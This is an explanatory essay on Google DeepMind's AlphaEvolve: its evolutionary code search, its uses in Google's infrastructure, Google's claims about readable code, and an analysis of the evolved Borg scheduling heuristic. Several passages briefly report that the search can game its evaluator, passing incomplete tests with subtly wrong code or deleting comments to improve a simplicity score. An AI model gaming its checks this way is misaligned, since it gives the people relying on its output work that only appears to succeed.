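# Readable code as Google's reason for deploying AlphaEvolve's infrastructure programs

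## What is AlphaEvolve, and what did Google deploy from it?

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system for improving computer programs. Large language models rewrite a program many times, an automatic test scores each version, and the better versions become the starting point for more rewriting. The result is ordinary source code. Google DeepMind announced the system in May 2025 and disclosed in the launch post, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), that such code was already in use in Google's data centers and in the training of Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. One of these programs helps assign jobs to machines in the data centers. Google preferred it to an approach based on neural networks, partly because engineers can read it.

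### How a run works

A person starts a run by supplying a program that works, even if badly, and an *evaluator*, an automatic test that runs each candidate program and scores it. Comments in the program mark the blocks that the system may rewrite, and the rest stays fixed. According to the launch white paper, *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the first version can be as crude as one-line functions that return constants.

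Google's tutorial for its cloud customers uses a small geometry problem, in which 26 circles must fit into a square with the sum of their radii as large as possible. The starting program puts one circle in the middle, eight in an inner ring and sixteen in an outer ring. It never places the 26th, which ends up in a corner. The evaluator adds up the radii. If circles overlap or cross the edge, it returns a score of minus infinity and a note on what went wrong, and the note goes into later prompts.

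The software then repeats one cycle. It draws a program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few other successful ones for inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code, their scores and any background the user supplied, such as equations or papers. A language model proposes a change, normally as lines to find and lines to replace them with. The software applies the change, the evaluator runs the new program, and promising programs go into the database with their scores, where they may be used in later prompts. In 2025 Google used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The tutorial's current settings split the work the same way, with 70% of the weight on Gemini 3.5 Flash and the rest on a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

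Testing a candidate program can take far more computing time than writing it. An AlphaEvolve run needs thousands of model calls, while FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, needed millions, so Novikov and colleagues could spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate. AlphaEvolve runs the quick tests first and drops candidates that do badly before the longer ones.

The database keeps programs that differ from the top scorer as well as the top scorer itself, because otherwise the search would soon get stuck on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to encryption code, lists program length and code complexity among the traits used to keep the population varied. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same starting program every time instead of programs from the database, results on two mathematical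 problems got clearly worse.

This cycle selects programs by score, so a tangled program that scores higher beats a clear one unless the user asks for readable code. A user who wants simple code can have a separate language model grade each candidate for simplicity, then add that grade to the score or discard candidates that fail. Novikov and colleagues give simplicity as their example of this option, but they do not mention using it in their account of the infrastructure work. FunSearch evolved a single function of ten to twenty lines at most, while AlphaEvolve can evolve hundreds of lines across a whole file, so "readable" may describe code an engineer understands at a glance or code that takes days to review.

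The quality of AlphaEvolve's results depends mostly on the evaluator. Google's tutorial says the marked blocks keep the search from gaming its own score. They do stop a candidate from editing the test, but a candidate can still do well on a test that leaves something out. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service*, a trade-press report, gives the example of fast code with subtle errors that the tests don't catch. Writing a good evaluator is also slow. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on how specialists use the system for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that steered AlphaEvolve toward valid answers.

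### Three ways to choose a machine

Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, and two machines have room for it. Machine A has 5 cores and 32 gigabytes free, and machine B has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes free. If the job goes to A, it leaves 1 core and 24 gigabytes, and few later jobs can use so much memory with so little processing power. Engineers call a machine's free capacity *stranded resources* when no job can use it because another resource on that machine has run out. If the job goes to B, it leaves 4 cores and 8 gigabytes, exactly enough for another job like it.

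An engineer might write a rule that prefers the machine where the job takes similar shares of the free cores and the free memory. The shares are 80% and 25% on A and 50% each on B, so the rule picks B. A short, explicit rule like this, which gives a good but not provably best decision, is a *heuristic*. An *evolved program* is source code that a language model has repeatedly rewritten, with automatic scoring selecting which versions to keep. It can be a heuristic of this kind, with a formula that no person devised. Because the engineer receives the source code, she can work out by hand which machine the rule will pick for any job.

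A *neural policy* is a trained neural network that makes the decision itself. Its inputs are the same four numbers about free capacity, the job's needs, and perhaps hundreds of other measurements. The network multiplies and adds them in layers to produce a preference for A or B. Training usually means reinforcement learning, in which the network tries placements, often in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, the *weights*, to make high-reward placements more likely. The engineer receives a file of weights and some code to run them. She can read that code, but it would look the same whether the policy was good or terrible. She can test the policy on as many jobs as she likes, but she cannot point to a line of code that made it choose B.

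A *learned predictor* is a trained model that supplies an estimate to a rule written in code, which makes the decision. For example, the model might estimate how long a job will run, and the rule might then place it on a machine with jobs that should end at about the same time, so that the whole machine becomes free at once. The engineer receives both the source code and the model's weights, and can read how the rule uses the estimate but not how the model arrived at it.

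Reading an evolved program does not always explain the decisions it leads to. In the white paper's example of marked blocks, AlphaEvolve can rewrite the code that defines an image-recognition network and its training method. Google later used AlphaEvolve to improve a neural network that looks for workable settings for electricity grids. People can read the evolved code in such cases, but the decisions come from the network's weights, which the code only helps to produce. In Google's scheduling and kernel work, the code itself makes the decisions, so reading it explains them.

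### Schedulers, kernels and circuit descriptions

A data center receives a constant stream of jobs, and a *cluster scheduler* decides which of its thousands of machines runs each one. Google's cluster manager, Borg, does this by finding the machines that have room for a job and then ranking them.

A *kernel* is a low-level program that performs one operation, such as matrix multiplication, on an accelerator chip. Training a language model consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a small saving in one kernel is repeated many times. Large matrices do not fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides the work into blocks called tiles. A *tiling heuristic* is the rule for choosing the tile sizes. These sizes affect how long the multiplication takes, and the best ones depend on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip.

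Chip designers also work in code. At the *register-transfer level* (RTL), they describe, usually in Verilog, which bits a circuit stores from one clock tick to the next and what logic computes the new ones. Other tools then turn this description into a layout of logic gates. A fault in the finished chip is far harder to fix than a fault in software.

### Four applications, in different stages of use

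Novikov and colleagues describe four uses of AlphaEvolve in Google's own computing systems. It evolved a new rule for how Borg ranks machines for a pending job. It evolved a tiling heuristic for a matrix-multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini. It rewrote part of the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), an accelerator chip Google designs for its own use. It also edited compiler-generated intermediate code for a model that answers requests on graphics processors. That code performs *attention*, the operation a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another.

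Of these, the scheduling rule had been in use the longest. According to Google DeepMind, it had been in production for over a year when AlphaEvolve launched, so Google must have introduced it by the spring of 2024. Novikov and colleagues credit the rule to an early version of AlphaEvolve and report that Google rolled it out to its entire fleet. Google was also using the tiling heuristic in production, to train Gemini.

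As of May 2025, Google had integrated the circuit change into the design of an upcoming TPU. For the attention code, the white paper by Novikov and colleagues gives measured speedups and reports that human experts confirmed the final version was correct. It mentions no deployment, only the potential to build such improvements into existing compilers.

Google DeepMind's launch post blurs these differences a little by describing algorithms "deployed" over the past year across data centers, hardware and software. Judging by the white paper, two of the four were running, one was in a chip design and one was a demonstration. Of the two running, only the scheduling rule came with an explicit comparison to a neural alternative.

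### From research system to cloud product

At launch, outsiders could not use AlphaEvolve, though Google planned an early-access program for selected academics. On 9 December 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) invited companies with measurable optimization problems to apply for a private preview.

Google's next account of its own use was Google DeepMind's impact report *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May 2026. The report describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure that is past pilot testing, and as a regular tool in the design of its next TPUs. The new applications include rules for deciding which data to drop from a cache, and heuristics for how Spanner, Google's distributed database, reorganizes stored data. The Spanner change cut the amount of data written to storage, relative to the amount in the original request, by 20%. AlphaEvolve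 also supplied ideas for compiler optimizations that make software take up less space. The report includes none of the resulting code, so readers outside Google cannot check how readable it is.

It also includes a statement from Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, about a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google put it directly into the silicon of its next-generation TPUs. That is hard to reconcile with the circuit change Novikov and colleagues described a year earlier, a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. Dean does not identify his circuit, so he may mean the same change or a later, stranger one. Which one he means matters for judging whether engineers found the design easy to follow.

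On 9 July 2026 Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. Beyer (2026) promises them "human-readable, optimized code" in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, so readability is now part of how Google sells the service. Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that builds prompts. Customers supply the evaluator and run it on their side, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*.

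Early customers have used the product at very different scales. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks, while the retailer Coolblue improved its demand forecasts in about 200 iterations. Engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, kept control of the benchmark, the review and the decision to release. These are customers' own accounts, published on Google's site, and InfoQ found no independent benchmarks for the announcement's performance figures.

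## What did Google claim about readability, and for which deployments?

Novikov and colleagues compare the scheduling rule with a neural alternative in a single sentence of the white paper. They write that Google chose AlphaEvolve over "a deep reinforcement learning approach" because its code performed better and also offered "clear advantages in interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment". They call these "essential qualities for a mission-critical system".

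Better performance comes first in that explanation, and Google also based the rollout on performance. It tested the evolved rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and deployed it after it beat the heuristic then in production. Measurements across the fleet later showed that the rule recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. Readability had little bearing on the comparison with the older heuristic, because AlphaEvolve had started from that heuristic and engineers had source code either way.

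Readability matters only in the comparison with reinforcement learning, about which Novikov and colleagues give almost no information. They don't describe the network or its training, or report its score. It may have been a finished policy that Google ran in the same simulator, or an option that engineers considered and dropped. "Better performance" suggests that someone measured both, but the 0.7% is not the code's lead over reinforcement learning. If the code did perform better, Google gave up no performance for readability, so the choice doesn't show how much it would have given up.

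The launch post makes a weaker claim than the white paper. In the post, Google DeepMind lists the same four qualities as "operational advantages of human-readable code", but changes "better performance" to "strong performance" and doesn't mention the neural reinforcement learning approach it had turned down. The phrase "human-readable" also comes from the post. In the white paper's scheduling passage, Novikov and colleagues write only of a "code solution".

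### The other three applications

For each application, the table gives the comparison Novikov and colleagues make and the reasons they offer, with wording from the launch post where it adds something.

| Application | Compared with | Reason given for using it | Words about reading or trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule for Borg | The heuristic in production; a deep reinforcement learning approach | Better performance, then the four qualities | "interpretability, debuggability, predictability, and ease of deployment"; in the launch post, "human-readable code" |
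| Tiling heuristic for a Gemini kernel | Search-based autotuning; a heuristic written by experts | 23% average kernel speedup over the experts' heuristic; 1% less Gemini training time; days of work instead of months | Nothing about reading; correctness "maintained by construction" |
| TPU arithmetic circuit | The existing, highly optimized Verilog | Removes unnecessary bits, early in the design process | Proposals in Verilog, "fostering trust and simplifying adoption" |
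| Attention code for graphics processors | The code the compiler had generated | 32% speedup of the kernel; 15% speedup of the steps around it | Nothing about readability as an advantage; experts confirmed the final code |

Google's argument for the tiling heuristic is that it saves engineers' time. Autotuning searches possible block sizes for the fastest, and engineers must repeat it whenever the matrix shapes change, which interrupts their research. A heuristic works for any shape, but writing a good one by hand takes a deep understanding of both the kernel and the chip. AlphaEvolve offered a way to get one without months of expert work ("weeks" in the launch post). Readability would have been a weak argument, because the experts' heuristic was also code, and an engineer can look up and time the block sizes an autotuner chooses.

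Novikov and colleagues make a claim about readability in the circuit passage, where they call it a "key advantage" that AlphaEvolve proposes its changes in Verilog, the language hardware engineers already use. But designers read a Verilog proposal before they build the chip, whereas an engineer may have to read a scheduling rule at any time while it is in use. A neural policy was also not a realistic alternative for the circuit, because an arithmetic circuit has to return the right bits every time. A closer alternative would be a tool that improves the circuit later in the design process, when designers no longer work in Verilog. Novikov and colleagues report that such tools independently found the same saving.

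In its launch post, Google DeepMind writes that proposing changes in Verilog promotes "a collaborative approach" between AI and hardware engineers. The post's account of the circuit does not use the word "trust", and Google gives no evidence that the choice of language made designers trust the change more.

The attention code is the least readable of the four. Compilers produce this intermediate code for debugging, and Novikov and colleagues note that developers are not meant to edit it directly. AlphaEvolve produced code here too, but Google doesn't present its readability as an advantage. Its closest claim, in the launch post, is that such optimizations help experts find bottlenecks and bring the improvements into their own code.

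VentureBeat, a technology news site, extended the readability claim to all four results (scheduling, kernel, attention and circuit) when it drew a lesson for companies from them. It described AlphaEvolve's output as human-readable code that can go through existing review and validation, and counted this as a reason such deployments carry less risk. That description is reasonable for a short scheduling rule or a small Verilog edit. Experts reviewed the attention code by confirming that the low-level program was correct for every possible input, and being able to read it would have been only the start of that work.

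### Four qualities that Google does not define

Novikov and colleagues don't explain what they mean by interpretability, debuggability, predictability or ease of deployment. Pushmeet Kohli, a Google DeepMind research executive who co-wrote the white paper, discussed simplicity and interpretability in a 2025 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli on AI's Scientific Revolution*. He said that "we don't have a sort of crisp definition of it" and that both depend on the human observer. Any test of Google's claim therefore has to specify who is reading the code, since an engineer who maintains Borg will follow code that a newcomer cannot.

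In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished three ways a machine learning model can be transparent. *Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole, *decomposability* its individual parts, and *algorithmic transparency* the algorithm that trained it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines a model as simulatable if a person can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output for a given input.

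Interpretability can be tested if it means simulatability, which is whether an engineer can work out a decision by hand. A tester could give engineers the scheduling rule, a job and two machines, and ask which machine the rule will pick. Guessing would be right half the time, so the engineers would have to do clearly better than that within a set time. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) reports a similar survey, with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output. Respondents also answered questions about how the formula would behave as one of its variables moved through a range, which tests whether people understand the formula's parts.

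A program is not necessarily interpretable just because it is code. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person cannot work through a very large number of simple rules in her head. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, also requires every input of a decomposable model to be readily interpretable. The scheduling rule meets this condition because its inputs are plain amounts of processor capacity and memory, but a rule that also used a learned predictor's estimate would not.

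A program is *debuggable* if an engineer can trace a bad decision to a line of code and fix the fault by changing that line, without making other decisions worse. A tester could plant faults in copies of a program and record how long engineers take to find them and whether the repairs work on new cases. A program can be debuggable without being simulatable. Nobody can keep several hundred lines in her head, but an engineer can run them one at a time on the job that went wrong and see where the numbers stop making sense.

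A useful test of *predictability* is whether an engineer can put limits on a program's output for inputs that nobody has tried. The word could also mean only that the same input always gives the same output, but that test is less useful because a neural network with fixed weights can pass it too. If the last line of a tiling heuristic caps the block size at 512, the engineer knows without running a test that no matrix will get a larger block. She could get the same guarantee for a neural policy by adding a cap in ordinary code after the network, but the guarantee would come from that code, and she would learn nothing from it about what the network does below the cap.

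*Ease of deployment* means that engineers can ship a change, and withdraw it, through the process they already use for software. A tester could measure it by counting the extra services, special hardware and approval steps that each option needs, and by timing a rollback. It depends very little on whether anyone can read the program, since ten thousand lines of tangled code can go through the same release system as ten clear ones. The launch post therefore gives readability somewhat too much credit when it lists ease of deployment among the advantages of *human-readable* code.

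None of these tests covers Lipton's algorithmic transparency, and an evolved program does poorly on it. An engineer may be able to calculate every decision a rule makes and still not know why a language model proposed its formula. The run's record of earlier versions and their scores shows that a change helped on the evaluator's test cases, but not why.

### The argument in 2023

Google DeepMind made a version of the readability argument 17 months before it announced AlphaEvolve. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) announced an earlier system, *FunSearch*, on 14 December 2023 and described its use on online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one after another and a program must fit them into as few bins as possible. They named the allocation of computing jobs in data centers as one application of bin packing.

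The 2023 FunSearch paper acknowledged that neural networks and reinforcement learning had "proven to be effective too" on such problems, but said that these methods "may also require significant resources to deploy", whereas FunSearch produced "code that can be easily inspected and deployed". The later argument about Borg is similar, except that the 2023 paper did not claim that code outperformed reinforcement learning. It reported better results than established heuristics, and its case against neural methods was about practicality.

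The accompanying research paper, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), is more specific. It calls decision procedures written in a standard programming language "crucially easier to deploy" than neural networks, because networks typically need specialized hardware and because it is "notoriously hard" to verify that a network meets its design specifications. Of the four qualities, these reasons concern ease of deployment and predictability.

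Interpretability served a different purpose in that paper. Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that programs tend to be more interpretable than "a mere enumeration of the solution", such as a long list of vectors that solves a mathematical problem. This proved useful when they read one evolved program and noticed that it treated the coordinates of its vectors in a highly symmetric way. They used this insight in the next search and got better results. Fawzi and Romera Paredes also quote Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician who worked on the project, as saying of such programs, "When I study them, I learn something."

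The FunSearch team had good evidence that experts can learn mathematics from evolved code, but not that such code helps operators run a data center more safely. In the later white paper, Novikov and colleagues list both interpretability and ease of deployment among the advantages over deep reinforcement learning, but they cite no operational example comparable to the mathematical one.

To help keep its programs readable, FunSearch also favored "higher-scoring and shorter programs" when it chose earlier programs to show the language model. Novikov and colleagues mention no such preference in describing AlphaEvolve's database. The scheduling rule may be simple partly because AlphaEvolve had to write only a function that turns four numbers into a priority score.

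### Kohli's account of the choice

Kohli's interview gives the fullest explanation from anyone at Google of why engineers wanted code. He recalled that DeepMind had trained reinforcement learning agents to play Go and StarCraft, then adapted the approach to search for matrix multiplication algorithms. The researchers wanted results that were easier to interpret. Google also had practical problems such as data-center scheduling, where using a reinforcement learning agent would mean having "a neural network deciding which workloads go to which computers". If something broke, he said, nobody would know how to debug it. Engineers would rather have a piece of code "that they can interpret and they can run".

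Kohli's account differs from the white paper on performance. He told Sequoia Capital that with a typical reinforcement learning agent, "you might get better results, but it might come at the cost of interpretability". In the comparison that Novikov and colleagues report in the white paper, the code gave better results than reinforcement learning. Both statements can be true, because Kohli was describing what the researchers might have expected from a typical agent, not the outcome of that comparison. But his version of the readability argument implies that engineers might accept a worse scheduler in order to be able to debug it, whereas in the white paper's version they didn't have to make that trade-off.

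In its summary of the episode on the podcast page, Sequoia Capital makes the stronger claim that engineers prefer interpretable code "even with slightly lower performance". Kohli does not say this in his discussion of scheduling, so it should not count as Google's account of what happened with Borg.

Kohli also said that most of AlphaEvolve's evaluators were programs and that his team had not used people to judge candidates during a run. He gave a hypothetical example of a mathematician picking the most elegant of several solutions that perform equally well. By his account, the scheduling rule was readable because AlphaEvolve searched among programs instead of training a network. He did not describe anyone scoring the candidates for clarity.

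### From a reason for one deployment to a product description

After the launch, Google mostly stopped using the readability argument for its own infrastructure. When Vuskovic and Nawalgaria announced the private preview in December 2025, they repeated the scheduling, kernel and chip-design results without mentioning readability. The May 2026 impact report doesn't cite readability for the newer infrastructure uses either. In it, Dean praises a circuit as "counterintuitive", which, if anything, suggests that the design was harder to understand.

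The readability claim appeared again in July 2026, when Beyer promised human-readable code without limiting the promise to scheduling or any other kind of problem. InfoQ went slightly further and described a search that continues until it converges on such code, which suggests that readability is one of the search's criteria.

Google's instructions to customers are more cautious. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration* advises customers who need readable code to add code length or cognitive complexity, a measure of how hard a program's logic is to follow, as a secondary score. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve can shrink a file by up to 50% without making it perform worse. It also warns that the language model will exploit a crude measure of simplicity, for example by deleting every comment to reduce the number of characters, which would improve the score but make the code harder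 to read.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* compares the product with other ways of solving optimization problems, including Bayesian optimization and classical mathematical programming. The comparison does not consider readability or include reinforcement learning as an alternative. Google Cloud also tells customers not to use AlphaEvolve to clean up code style.

Some customers have valued readable results. In the announcement by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, Kenny Heitritter of the quantum-computing company qBraid says that AlphaEvolve returned "something we could read, verify, and understand". In the same announcement, Klarna's engineers praise "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried", which sounds like code that would take longer to review. Google lets customers decide how much of the code to read. The last step in Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices*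 is to take the best program from the run and "implement it directly into your system architecture", with no separate step for an engineer to read it first.

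## What can an engineer learn by reading the scheduling heuristic?

Novikov and colleagues print the scheduling rule in the white paper as a seven-line Python function. With school algebra, a reader can work out how it ranks any two machines and find cases where the ranking is strange, but she can't tell from the code why the rule suits Google's data centers or how much capacity it saves.

The function treats scheduling as online bin packing, a problem FunSearch was applied to in 2023, except that each item has two sizes. Each machine is a bin with some free processor capacity (CPU) and memory, and each job takes some of both. If a machine runs out of one, the rest of the other is stranded, meaning no new job can use it.

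The function receives four numbers: the CPU and memory that the job requests, and the CPU and memory free on one machine. It divides each request by the free amount to get two shares. If *c* is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would take, and *m* is the share of its free memory, the function returns

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and a higher score makes Borg more likely to choose the machine.

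The production code may differ from the published function, which is in Python. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) reports that all of Borg's components were written in C++. Google's engineers may also have added checks or terms around the function, so the algebra below describes only the published version.

### How the score combines size and shape

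The four terms form two pairs. The first pair, c + m, measures how much of the machine's free capacity the job would use. On a machine with room for the job, neither c nor m can exceed 1, so this pair lowers the score by between 0 and 2 points.

The second pair, m/c + c/m, measures how far the job's proportions differ from the machine's. It depends only on the ratio between the two shares, so the machine's size doesn't affect it. When the shares are equal, the pair lowers the score by 2 points, the minimum. The reduction is 2.5 points when one share is twice the other, 4.25 at four times, and 10.1 at ten times. Small mismatches therefore add little to the penalty, but a bad enough mismatch outweighs any advantage in size.

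If a job takes equal shares of a machine's free CPU and free memory, such as a quarter of each, the ratio of free CPU to free memory stays the same. Similar jobs can then keep using the machine until both resources run out together.

When a machine's free CPU and memory are in the same ratio as the job's requirements, c equals m and the score becomes −(2 + 2c), which rises as c falls. Among such machines, the function therefore favors the one with the most free capacity. The score is just under −2 for a huge, nearly empty machine and −4 for a machine that the job would fill completely.

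A nearly empty machine has enough extra space to outscore an exact fit unless the mismatch between c and m is worse than about 3.7 to 1. On such a machine, c and m are both close to zero, so almost the whole score comes from the mismatch. If one share is r times the other, the score is about −(r + 1/r), which equals the exact fit's −4 when r = 2 + √3, or about 3.7.

An engineer could work this out by hand without running the function. She could also see that CPU and memory are interchangeable in the formula. A mismatch that leaves too much CPU gets the same penalty as an equal mismatch that leaves too much memory, regardless of what Google pays for each.

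### A job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes

Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes of memory, and four machines have room for it.

| Machine | Free before | c | m | Score | Free after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 | 6 CPUs, 24 GB |
| Medium | 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 CPUs, 8 GB |
| Small | 2 CPUs, 8 GB | 1 | 1 | −4.0 | Nothing |
| CPU-heavy | 16 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.125 | 0.5 | −4.875 | 14 CPUs, 8 GB |

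The function picks the large machine. The first three machines all have 4 gigabytes free for each free CPU, the same ratio the job requires, so they differ only in size. Placing the job on any of them strands no CPU or memory if later jobs have similar proportions.

The CPU-heavy machine ranks last even though it has the most free CPU. If the job went there, a second job like it would use up the remaining memory and leave 12 CPUs idle. The machine could otherwise hold two jobs that each need 8 CPUs and 8 gigabytes, with nothing left over. After taking the first job, it could hold only one of these, and 6 CPUs would be left without memory. Making the machine ten times larger would raise its score only to −4.31, still below the score of the exact fit.

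Choosing the large machine also has a drawback, because it was the only one of the four that could have taken a job needing 8 CPUs and 32 gigabytes. Once the small job is on it, that bigger job fits nowhere, although the four machines still have 28 CPUs and 64 gigabytes free between them. Engineers call this *fragmentation*, meaning that enough capacity is free in total but in pieces that are too small. The function is good at avoiding stranded resources but, at least in this example, bad at avoiding fragmentation.

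*Best fit*, the textbook alternative, fills machines as tightly as possible, so it would put the job on the small machine and keep the large one open for a bigger job. The published function does the opposite, which an engineer can see from the sign in front of c + m.

### Borg's earlier scoring rules

Google had already tried both extremes by 2015. Verma and colleagues report that Borg first used a variant of E-PVM, which combined a machine's different resources into a single cost and placed each new job where it would raise that cost least. This spread the load across all the machines and left each one spare capacity for spikes, but it also caused fragmentation, especially for jobs that needed most of a machine. Google's engineers sometimes called the method "worst fit".

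Best fit leaves some machines free of users' jobs, so large jobs are easy to place. But it leaves little slack when users or Borg misjudge how much a job will need, and it hurts programs whose load comes in bursts. By 2015 Google had moved to a hybrid that tried to reduce stranded resources and packed jobs about 3–5% more efficiently than best fit on Google's workloads.

The evolved function also combines the two approaches in a way. It spreads jobs out among machines of the right shape, as E-PVM did, and its ratio terms steer jobs away from machines where they would strand resources. Outsiders can't tell whether AlphaEvolve invented the ratio terms or only rearranged something already in the rule it replaced, because Verma and colleagues describe the 2015 hybrid without giving its formula, and Novikov and colleagues don't print the production heuristic that AlphaEvolve started from.

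The idea of packing jobs by several resources at once is older than AlphaEvolve. *Multi-resource Packing for Cluster Schedulers* describes Tetris, a scheduler that accounts for all of a job's resource needs to avoid fragmentation and also prioritizes jobs with less work remaining. The evolved function has no term for remaining work.

The history is more complicated for Google's virtual machines, which customers rent as if they were separate computers. *LAVA* (2024), a paper on placing virtual machines by their expected lifetimes, reports that Borg had packed them for several years using a rule called Waste Minimization. The rule is meant to leave empty spaces in the shapes that future virtual machines are likely to need, counting storage as well as CPU and memory. It replaced best fit because it made room for large virtual machines more often and used resources more efficiently.

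*LAVA* appeared in December 2024, months after the evolved rule had gone into production. Google may use different packing rules for virtual machines and ordinary jobs, in which case the "entire fleet" that Novikov and colleagues mention is less uniform than the phrase suggests. The published function scores only the current job and machine, without a forecast of future demand like Waste Minimization's.

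### Oddities that reading brings to light

The function's variable names are misleading. A residual is normally what remains, but `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual` hold the shares of CPU and memory that the job would take. On the large machine in the example, `cpu_residual` is 0.25, while the share remaining would be 0.75. The axes of the colored score map beside the function use the same word.

The division shows that the function subtracts points for capacity used, which makes it spread jobs out. A reader who trusts the names in the code could think it subtracts points for capacity left over, which would make it a form of best fit. Two engineers could both say they had read the code and still disagree about whether it packs jobs together or spreads them out. The function is short, so they could quickly settle this by checking the arithmetic.

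An engineer reading the function can also spot a possible crash. If a job requests no CPU, c is zero and m/c divides by zero. If it requests no memory, c/m does too. The published code doesn't guard against either case. Python would stop with an error. In C++, the usual floating-point arithmetic would return infinity, so every machine would score minus infinity and the function could not rank them. The surrounding code may reject such requests or replace a zero with a small positive number. Google has also run the rule in production long enough to have encountered the problem if it arises.

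A machine with no free CPU could also cause a division by zero, in the function's first calculation. Borg would normally have excluded such a machine for lack of room, but in 2015 it counted a machine as having room if evicting lower-priority jobs would free enough. A full machine could therefore reach the function with a zero if `free` includes only unclaimed capacity, but not if it also includes capacity Borg could reclaim. The seven lines don't define `free`, so an engineer would have to look elsewhere in Borg.

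Less obviously, the function can also rank an exact fit below a machine that would be left with unusable CPU. Suppose the example included a fifth machine with 3 CPUs and 8 gigabytes free. The job would take two-thirds of its CPU and all its memory, for a score of −3.83. That beats the small machine's −4.0, although the job would fill the small machine perfectly and would leave the fifth with one CPU stranded for lack of memory. If the fifth machine had 4 CPUs free instead, it would tie with the exact fit and strand two.

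The c + m part of the score causes this. Extra free CPU makes c smaller, which raises the score, and for a small mismatch the ratio terms lower it by less. For a given memory share m, the score is highest when c = m/√(1 + m), which is always below m. The difference is tiny on a machine with plenty of room. When the job takes all the memory, the highest-scoring machine has about 41% more free CPU than the job needs.

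The exact fit leaves these two machines better able to serve later jobs, because 3 free CPUs and 8 gigabytes can hold anything that 2 CPUs and 8 gigabytes can. The spare CPU may still help, since Verma and colleagues say that spreading jobs out leaves headroom for load spikes. Jobs that take all of a machine's remaining memory may also be uncommon. An engineer who found this could reasonably leave it alone, or write a variant without it and test both.

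The heuristic can send jobs that request very little CPU to machines with little CPU free. In 2015, 20% of Google's lower-priority tasks requested less than a tenth of a CPU core. For a job that requests 0.05 cores and 1 gigabyte of memory, a machine with 8 cores and 32 gigabytes free scores −5.24, and a machine with 1 core and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.31. The heuristic picks the second machine because its score is higher, and the job uses memory there that would otherwise probably be stranded.

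The function packs machines well by sending jobs that request little CPU to machines where other jobs have claimed most of it, but this could slow some batch jobs. Verma and colleagues explain that some batch jobs request little CPU to be easier to place, then try to run on whatever CPU other jobs leave unused. The slowdown may be small, since most tasks in 2015 used much less than they requested, and a machine can have unused CPU even when all of it is claimed. Still, an operator who heard complaints about slow batch jobs could suspect a specific line of the function.

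### Borg removes unsuitable machines first

Before ranking machines for a job, Borg finds those that have enough available resources and meet the job's constraints, such as a particular processor type or operating system version. This step is called *feasibility checking*. The evolved function only helps rank the machines that pass, so Borg would still place jobs on valid machines if the function were much worse.

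If someone deleted the minus sign at the front of the formula, Borg would tend to choose the machines the function currently ranks last, and Google would strand a great deal of capacity. But each job would still start on a machine that could run it, because the function can reorder the list of suitable machines but can't add to it. This is why Novikov and colleagues call its decisions "effectively correct by construction."

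In 2015, Borg's master process provided a second safeguard by checking the placements the scheduler proposed. The scheduler worked from its own copy of the cluster's state, which could be slightly out of date, so the master refused any placement that no longer made sense and left the scheduler to try again.

A placement can be "correct" in this narrow sense and still harm other users, because Borg in 2015 could kill lower-priority jobs to make room on the machine that scoring had selected. Another part of the score was meant to keep such evictions few and limited to unimportant jobs. The filter also can't protect Borg from a scoring function that crashes or runs slowly. Several of Google's *cells*, the groups of machines that Borg manages as units, received more than 10,000 tasks a minute in 2015, so a slow function would soon have caused a backlog.

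Borg's design keeps the placements safe whether or not anyone can read the function. A neural policy ranking behind the same filter would also have produced valid placements. Reading the function helps with the quality of the ranking, which the filter doesn't protect.

### What the function leaves out

An engineer who had read the function still couldn't say for certain where Borg would put the job in the example, because Borg's choice also depends on other objectives. In 2015 these included users' preferences, how many jobs Borg would have to evict, and whether a machine already had the software the job needed. Borg also spread tasks across separate power supplies and other *failure domains*, so that one fault would not stop them all.

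These objectives can matter more than packing. *LAVA* reports that Borg compares scores *lexicographically*, moving to the next objective only to break a tie. Packing is among the last objectives, so that better packing never comes at the expense of the other goals. If Borg treats ordinary jobs as *LAVA* describes for virtual machines, the evolved function only helps choose between machines that tie on every higher-priority objective.

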